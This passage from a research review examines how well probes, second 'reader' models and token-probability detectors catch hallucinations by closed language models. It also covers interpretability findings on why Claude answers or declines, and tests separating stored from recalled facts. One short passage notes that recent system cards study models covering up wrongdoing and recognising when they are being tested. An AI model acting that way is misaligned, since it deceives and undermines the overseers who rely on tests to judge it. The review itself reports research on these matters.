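On the long factual answers, a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported entities caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the researchers removed borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model got right in all five samples or wrong in all five. This filter also doesn't isolate confident errors, because five wrong samples may contain five different answers.

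Obeso and colleagues then tested each of the stronger probes on text from the other four models. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. Probes on larger readers did better whichever model wrote the text, and every probe did worse on text from larger writers. They suggest that a larger writer may state true facts that a smaller reader never learned, which makes those facts hard to tell from inventions. They also note that larger readers had more added weights to train, which could explain part of their advantage. None of the five writers was a closed model.

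*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found a similar effect of reader size with a different kind of detector. The method places a few trained vectors among the tokens the model receives, alongside an ordinary linear probe. On the models' own answers to almost 18,000 TriviaQA test questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856 for Qwen3-8B (95% interval for the gain 0.088 to 0.100) and from 0.755 to 0.868 for Qwen3-32B (0.106 to 0.121). The researchers then exchanged answers among three sizes of Qwen3, and between Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

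Each detector generally scored best on answers written by the model whose hidden states it used. This may mean that a model's hidden states hold information about its own errors that other models' hidden states lack. But the answers also differed between models, and some models' errors may be easier to detect. A fairer comparison tests different detectors on the same answers. In that comparison, the best detector was typically the one using hidden states from Qwen3-32B, the largest model, whichever model had written the answers. The size of the model supplying the hidden states mattered more than whether it had written the answers.

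If a separate reader model can detect errors in an answer almost as well as the model that wrote it, even a probe on the writer's own hidden states may rely mostly on how plausible the finished text looks. Shared training data is another possible explanation. Open models of similar size learn from much of the same web text, so a fact missing from one is often missing from the others, and signs that the reader doesn't know a fact can indicate that the writer doesn't either. This should work less well when the writer knows much more than the reader.

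### Readers with a document to check against

The published reader results on GPT-4 come from an easier task. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) and *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) both used RAGTruth, a dataset in which the writer must base its response only on a given document or set of records. The reader receives the same source along with the response. A response is unsupported if it conflicts with the source or adds something the source doesn't contain.

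Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the reader's middle-layer hidden states over the response and trained a linear classifier on the result. They tested it on 2,700 responses, 450 from each of six writers. Singh and colleagues instead computed 18 kinds of feature from the reader's activity and the text, including the score of an existing hallucination detector. The table shows their results by writer. The interval in the fourth column is for Rathmayr and colleagues' classifier combined with a separate detector that marks unsupported passages.

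| Writer | Responses with unsupported content | Probe (Rathmayr) | Probe plus second detector, with 95% interval | 18 features, Gemma-2-9B reader (Singh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 of 450 (9.3%) | 0.811 | 0.872 (0.807–0.930) | 0.849 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% of 450 | 0.824 | 0.858 (0.789–0.918) | 0.837 |
| Four open models | 38% to 56% of 450 each | 0.842–0.916 | 0.875–0.934 | 0.814–0.843 |

There is no published confidence interval for the probe alone on GPT-4. By a standard approximation, its AUROC of 0.811 is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, given 42 unsupported responses and 408 supported ones. Singh and colleagues give no intervals for their GPT-4 results and used a different split of the data, so their higher AUROC of 0.849 doesn't show that their method is better.

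Combining all six writers inflates the score of Rathmayr and colleagues' probe, which was 0.894 on the whole test set but averaged 0.857 within single writers. The open writers produced unsupported content four to six times as often as the GPT models, so recognising the writer helps predict which responses contain it. Ranking responses only by their writer's overall rate of unsupported content would score about 0.72. The probe's default threshold also worked poorly for the GPT models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, compared with 0.76 overall.

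The probe does not seem to need training data from a particular writer to work on that writer's responses. When the researchers removed one writer at a time from the training data, the AUROC on that writer's responses changed by no more than about 0.02 in their stricter tests. Probing a reader also worked better than asking it directly. Probes on the four readers' hidden states scored 0.879 to 0.894, but the readers scored only 0.418 to 0.728 when a prompt asked them whether the response contained anything unsupported. The researchers tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

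Singh and colleagues tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth fell between 0.814 and 0.837. Size probably made so little difference because the source document supplies facts that the reader would otherwise need to have learned. The most important features measured how the reader's attention spread over the source document, and they made up over 88% of the total importance in one of the combined classifiers. These features can't be measured for an answer recalled from memory, because it has no source document.

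The two tasks also define an error differently. When a response is checked against a document, a false statement counts as supported if the document contains it, and a true one counts as unsupported if the document omits it. Rathmayr and colleagues trained another set of probes on ordinary question answering without documents, then tested them on RAGTruth, where the AUROCs fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. Those probes differed in other ways too, including a less precise version of the reader, so the drop doesn't exactly measure the difference between the tasks. But it gives no reason to expect that a probe that works on documents will also work on recalled facts.

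The two studies that tested recalled facts did not use a closed model to write the answers, and both studies that used GPT-4 supplied a source. Together, they do not show how well the hidden states of an open model reading GPT-4's answers reveal errors GPT-4 makes when recalling facts from memory.

### What a reader can detect

When an open model reads a closed model's answer, the open model's hidden states depend on its own weights and the text it receives. Suppose a closed model answers the same question with "1912" twice, once with a token probability of 0.99 and once with 0.3. The open model receives the same text both times, so it must give both answers the same score. It can detect the closed model's uncertainty only if that uncertainty shows in the text, for example as a hedge or a suspiciously vague date, and it doesn't show in a bare, confident answer.

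A model that reads another model's answer can still detect a conflict with its own knowledge. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to judge an answer from the question and answer alone, so the judgment does not depend on how confident the answering model was. The judging model chooses criteria, weights them and scores the answer on each one. In the paper's example, the question is which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, and the answer is "Norway". The judging model replies that the games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gives the answer 1 point out of 10.

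Having a model with different training read the answer can help catch confident errors. A probe on the model that wrote the answer may fail because that model's internal signals show no uncertainty, but the second model may have learned the fact correctly. The open models that Simhi and colleagues compared shared few of their errors, so one model could often correct another's. A second model is less likely to correct a misconception that is common on the web, since both models probably learned it.

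A probe can also learn what errors typically look like. Invented references tend to follow recognisable patterns, and so may invented court cases or statistics. These patterns could differ between the models that write the text, but Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral worked about as well after training on Llama's text as after training on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. It is unknown whether the patterns of open models resemble those of current closed ones. Response length, a crude feature of style, mattered little in the RAGTruth experiments, where comparing only responses of similar length reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

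Some of the signal for detecting errors comes from the question. Mrykhin and Malykh tested a version of their detector that makes its prediction before the model answers. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it beat an ordinary linear probe that used the hidden state after the answer. The two detectors differ in design as well as timing, but the result suggests that much of the useful information is about which questions are hard. An open model checking another model's answers can also recognise hard questions, which raises its average score but doesn't help it tell right answers to those questions from wrong ones.

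### Why obscure facts are the hardest case

The questions that a large closed model gets wrong are often about obscure facts, which a smaller reader is even less likely to have learned. In Obeso and colleagues' SimpleQA results, multiplying the share of questions each reader attempted by its accuracy on those questions gives about 21% correct for Llama-3.3-70B and between 2% and 6% for the other four. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly. The readers' low figures partly reflect abstentions, and a reader may recognise a wrong answer even when it could not produce the right one. Still, these readers probably lack the knowledge to check answers reliably on most SimpleQA questions.

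Suppose a closed model answers 1,000 obscure questions and gets 900 right, and an open model then checks the answers. The open model has learned the facts needed for 40% of the questions that the closed model got right, but for only 5% of those it got wrong, because the closed model fails on the most obscure questions.

| Closed model's answer | Reader confirms it | Reader has no knowledge | Reader contradicts it |
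|---|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 360 | 540 | 0 |
| Wrong (100) | 0 | 95 | 5 |

Rank the contradicted answers as most suspect, the unknown ones next and the confirmed ones last. A wrong answer then ranks above a right one in every pair except those where the reader knows neither fact, which are ties:

AUROC = 1 − ½ × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.715

The reader contradicted only five of the 100 errors, even though this result makes it look like a moderately useful detector. Flagging everything it can't confirm would catch all 100 errors but also flag 540 right answers, so about 16% of the flags would be correct, compared with 10% for flagging at random. If the test compared the unknown wrong answers only with the unknown right ones, the AUROC would be 0.5.

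Even when a model checks itself, filtering out wrong answers can also remove right ones. Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token looked suspect in its SimpleQA answers. At a threshold of 0.5, wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%. A weaker model checking a stronger one would probably discard a larger share of the stronger model's correct answers, since more of them would be unfamiliar to it.

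Using a larger reader than the ones in these studies would reduce the problem. But the closed model's knowledge grows too, and average scores will hide how the reader does on obscure questions if most test questions are easy. A useful test would take questions that a closed model answered from memory, keep the ones the reader can't answer unaided, and compare the closed model's right and wrong answers within that group. The test could use existing labelled text, such as the set of 157 GPT-3.5 biographies with false entities marked that Obeso and colleagues cite, or Farquhar and colleagues' labelled claims from GPT-4.

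### Detectors that use the writer's token probabilities

When a service returns token probabilities, outsiders have some direct evidence of the closed model's uncertainty. Researchers could train an error detector on the probabilities of open models, which are free to collect, and then apply it to those of a closed model. The detector would not need a reader or depend on another model's knowledge of the fact.

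*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum et al., 2026) presents such a detector, called GURI. Earlier detectors used only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. GURI also uses the tokens themselves, which helps distinguish uncertainty about facts ("big" or "small") from uncertainty about wording ("big" or "huge"). To handle models with different vocabularies, GURI breaks every token's text into pieces from one shared vocabulary and represents each piece by a fixed list of random numbers.

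The researchers trained GURI on one open model's answers and tested it on another's, in 18 transfers across three models and three question sets. In 17 of them, it beat a probability-only detector transferred the same way. Its average lead was 11 to 14 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the question set. But it beat a probability-only detector trained on the target model's own answers in only five transfers. When both the model and the question set changed, GURI did no better on average than simple confidence scores from the target model's token probabilities.

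These detectors therefore transfer between models more easily than conventional probes, which makes sense because a probability of 0.6 has the same basic meaning in every model. However, the transfers were all between open models. In a separate test on GPT-4.1, GURI scored 0.70 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, while the probability-only detector scored 0.64. Both scored 0.72 on TriviaQA. GURI's largest gain on GPT-4.1, from 0.65 to 0.74, came on questions where the prompt included a relevant passage.

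A detector trained on the open models would also be hard to apply to GPT-4.1, because it would receive inputs on a different scale. For the open models, Goldshtein and colleagues rescaled each log-probability using the average and spread over the entire vocabulary. They could not do this for GPT-4.1 because the service returned only ten candidates per token.

The grading method adds some doubt about what GURI detects. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, and a refusal usually counted as a hallucination. Refusals have easily recognised wording, so part of the benefit from using token identities may come from spotting them. The researchers also did not separate confident errors from hesitant ones. When a false answer has a token probability of 0.99, the other candidates have a combined probability of only 0.01, and GURI would have to rely on the identities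 of those tokens.

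## Evidence about what closed models know when they err

Developers can examine the internal activity of their own closed models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced what made it answer some questions and decline others.

### What makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline

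The neurons of a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often has several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of Claude's network, made of 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the next token was produced. The substitute only approximates Claude, so each trace is a hypothesis. To test it, they changed the features' activity in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed.

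One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers removed the chat format and had Claude continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The name of some sport is the natural continuation, and the model had no information about which one. In the chat format, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of such a person. The traces suggest the following mechanism:

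1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. These push the model towards an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, again by default, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan's, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

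Batkin's name doesn't trigger the third step, so the default stays in place. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

A model can err when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers reduced the activity of the "known" features enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson,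 one of the study's authors, who is less famous than Karpathy. Activating the "known answer" features made it invent one.

This mechanism explains why Claude gave a plausible guess about Karpathy instead of apologizing. It doesn't show that the guess had a high token probability, because the mechanism governs whether the model answers, and the model chooses the title afterwards. The answer sounded sure, but repeated sampling might have produced several different titles.

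If the mechanism is common, models should give unhedged false answers especially often about little-known details of well-known people and things. A detector that relied on the "known answer" features would tend to miss those errors, since the same features helped cause them. The weaker activity in the Karpathy prompt might still have served as a warning, but one example can't show whether activity is generally weaker for wrong answers than for right ones.

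### Limits of the method

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes, so the sample can't show what share of Claude's errors come from misplaced familiarity. Misplaced familiarity also doesn't explain errors like the one about hydrochloric acid, where the model had learned the fact.

Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Other interventions worked only when they were far stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests the traced features are only part of the mechanism. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, understanding one trace takes a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

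The plain-language account also oversimplifies these errors by attributing them to cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Claude's answer about Karpathy is in the right field, and Lindsey and colleagues explain the guess by the model's knowledge that he works on deep learning. They leave open whether the "known" features reflect a real assessment of what the model knows or just a guess based on how famous the name is.

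### Similar features in open models

Researchers had found a related mechanism in open models a few months earlier. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between. They then split the hidden state at the last token of each name into features and scored every feature:

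separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Each feature's score was the share of known entities for which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, so a feature active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scored 0.85. To find features that detect unknown entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One unknown-entity feature was active for the invented player Wilson Brown and for altered titles such as "20 Angry Men". The team found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

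Steering with these features changed how often the models declined to answer. Adding the "unknown entity" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known entity" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama. The features came from the base model but influenced the chat version, which suggests that instruction tuning reused a familiarity signal from pretraining.

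The results for Gemma and Claude are similar, but adding the "unknown entity" feature alone made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player, while the corresponding change in Claude did not. In Gemma, the feature also made later layers draw less on the tokens of the name, through which the model retrieves facts about an entity. The method used on Claude holds these connections between tokens fixed, so it could not show whether the same happens in Claude. Both teams used very strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

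Even so, this is direct evidence that one finding about open models carries over to a closed one. Models from three companies have internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and these features influence whether the models answer. The evidence doesn't show that models can detect errors. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, so its stated confidence did not fully reflect the internal distinction.

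They also searched for features that predict errors among questions a chat model did answer. The best one, in the older Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73, measured before the answer began. In ordinary text, this feature was active in passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its AUROC is modest compared with those of the better probes trained on labelled errors, and it covers both confident and hesitant errors. Lindsey and colleagues give no comparable figure for Claude.

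### Newer closed models

The summaries and headings of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, do not mention such a figure. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one section on factual hallucinations and a separate one on the models' internal activity. Its summary describes factual recall only in terms of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. The card for Claude Mythos Preview is divided the same way, and its headings on internal activity concern covering up wrongdoing and awareness of being tested. The summary of the Claude Sonnet 5 card reports fewer hallucinations but mentions internal representations only in connection with telling tests from real use.

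Anthropic examines the internal activity of its newer models, but apparently not to study factual errors. Summaries and headings can leave things out, so they are weak evidence that no internal measurement of these errors exists. Without a published measurement, claims about what the newest closed models "know" when they err have to rely on the models' behaviour.

### Testing storage and recall separately

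*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that use only a model's answers to separate facts the model never learned from facts it learned but fails to produce. The researchers applied the tests to 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the open Gemma 3 family. They sampled eight answers to each question, covering 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club).

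The storage test recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. One task gives the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asks it to continue. The other gives the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. A fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers on either task are right. Reasoning is switched off because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had not stored.

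The recall test removes the passage and asks four questions. Two ask for the item that comes later in the source, such as the club where Oasis first played, in different wordings. The other two reverse the question and ask which band first played at the club. A model must get more than half of the gradable answers right on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues run this test both with and without reasoning, which gives five categories:

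| Category | Stored | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they could not recall 25% to 33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26% to 34% according to its results. With reasoning, the share fell to 11% or 12%. Models designed to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

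Reasoning made right answers more consistent, so the recovery doesn't seem to come from sampling more varied answers. The questions also ask for single facts, which should not need several steps of deduction. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. This is plausible, although a model may also fail to recover unstored facts because it lacks the related knowledge needed to infer them.

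### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues ranked their Wikipedia pages by page views and compared facts from the most and least popular fifths. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the rare facts as the popular ones but recalled far fewer. In the table, recall is a share of stored facts, and the last column is the figure without reasoning plus the reported gain from reasoning.

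| Model and facts or questions | Stored | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 99.5% | 84.6% | about 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 94.5% | 63.3% | about 83% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | – | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | – | 74% | about 93% |

The multiple-choice results suggest that errors about reversed facts have a cause other than one-way learning. Earlier research had attributed these errors to one-way learning, in which a model trained on "A is B" might never learn that B is A. When the models could choose from a list of options, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could therefore often recognise an answer that they could not produce. Recognition is an easier task, though, since a model can succeed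 by ruling out the other options.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The rules make storage easier to demonstrate than recall, because a model has to pass only one of two storage tasks for each fact but all four recall questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six independently, it would pass the storage test on 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and the recall test on 0.9⁴ = 66%. About a third of the facts would look stored but inaccessible, even though all six were equally hard.

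A model that answers one question about a fact will usually answer the others, so real results are not independent and the rules probably account for a smaller part of the gap. GPT-5 also failed on about 17% of stored facts when only the direct questions counted. Some of the distinction is therefore probably real, but the 25% to 33% figure depends heavily on the strict definition of recall.

The passage in the storage test may also help a model guess the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting facts that are hard to guess from the context. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers have good reason to include in their training data. The storage rate of 95% or more may not hold for court cases, product manuals or other material that appears in fewer places.

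For the facts it covers, the study measures available knowledge better than the probability open models place on the right answer, because the model has to produce the whole answer. That probability can come from a first token shared by several names. The mix of errors also changes as models improve. In Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common. For GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of the facts it did not know. Research on small open models may therefore overstate how many of a large closed model's errors come from missing knowledge.

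### Correctness without confidence

Calderon and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not how confident the models were in them. Abstentions and answers that the grader could not classify made up less than 5% of responses and did not count towards a question's score, so most recall failures involve wrong answers. But a model that gave eight different wrong answers would get the same score as one that repeated a single wrong answer eight times.

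Regrouping the saved answers by meaning would separate these two cases. Eight samples are too few to establish high confidence, but researchers could use them to find possible confident errors and then sample those many more times.

The storage results also suggest how the familiarity mechanism could produce errors even when it works properly. A model might have stored a fact about a well-known band, and its "known" features might correctly indicate that it has relevant knowledge. If recall then fails, those features have already pushed the model towards answering, and it may give a false answer. Nobody has tested this in a closed model, because neither the study of Claude's internal activity nor the study of storage measured both.

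### Passing questions to a teammate

Another way to study a model's uncertainty is to see whether the model acts on it. Experiments on animals do this by letting them skip trials they find hard. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the idea into a game where a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the team tries to get as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes results from an earlier round so that the model can judge the teammate's ability. Ackerman had already asked the model every question outside the game to see which ones it could answer.

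A model that can detect and use its own uncertainty should pass mainly on the questions it would get wrong. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that eight of 11 models improved their accuracy this way on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, but only two did so on SimpleQA.

The models may have had some sense of what they knew despite their weak results on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed on too many. DeepSeek's model lost points because it changed right answers to wrong ones during the game. Changing a guess also lowers the score more in free recall, where there are no options to choose from. The correlation between passing on a question and getting it wrong beforehand is less affected by these problems, and the report found smaller differences between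 question sets when it used this score.

The correlation between passing on a question and being unable to answer it correctly was at most 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the model passes on exactly the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model would get 100 questions right and 100 wrong if it answered them all, but it passes on 100 of them. With a correlation of 0.3, it passes on 65 of the questions it would get wrong and 35 of those it would get right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 50% to 65%, but it still gets 35 wrong.

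Ackerman's later paper covers 17 models and controls for clues in the question, such as its topic and length. The highest correlation was 0.3, and results did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between short answers and multiple choice (P = 0.08). The earlier contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA is therefore poor evidence that models are less aware of gaps in their factual knowledge. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than either the model or its teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

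Models often relied on misleading clues when deciding whether to answer. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more often than they should have, which fits their low abstention rates on other tests. The newest models tested in the game date from August 2025, and later ones could be better at judging when to answer.

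For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also compared models' decisions to pass with the entropy of their original answers. The correlation reached almost 0.5, higher than any correlation with correctness. Models therefore seem to have access to some of the uncertainty in their token probabilities. Clues in the question can't easily explain the result, because Ackerman controlled for them here too. But a model that used this signal perfectly would still make confident errors, because those answers have low entropy. For example, GPT-4.1's entropy differed relatively little between right and wrong answers, and the earlier report describes the model as tending to be "either confidently wrong or uncertainly right".
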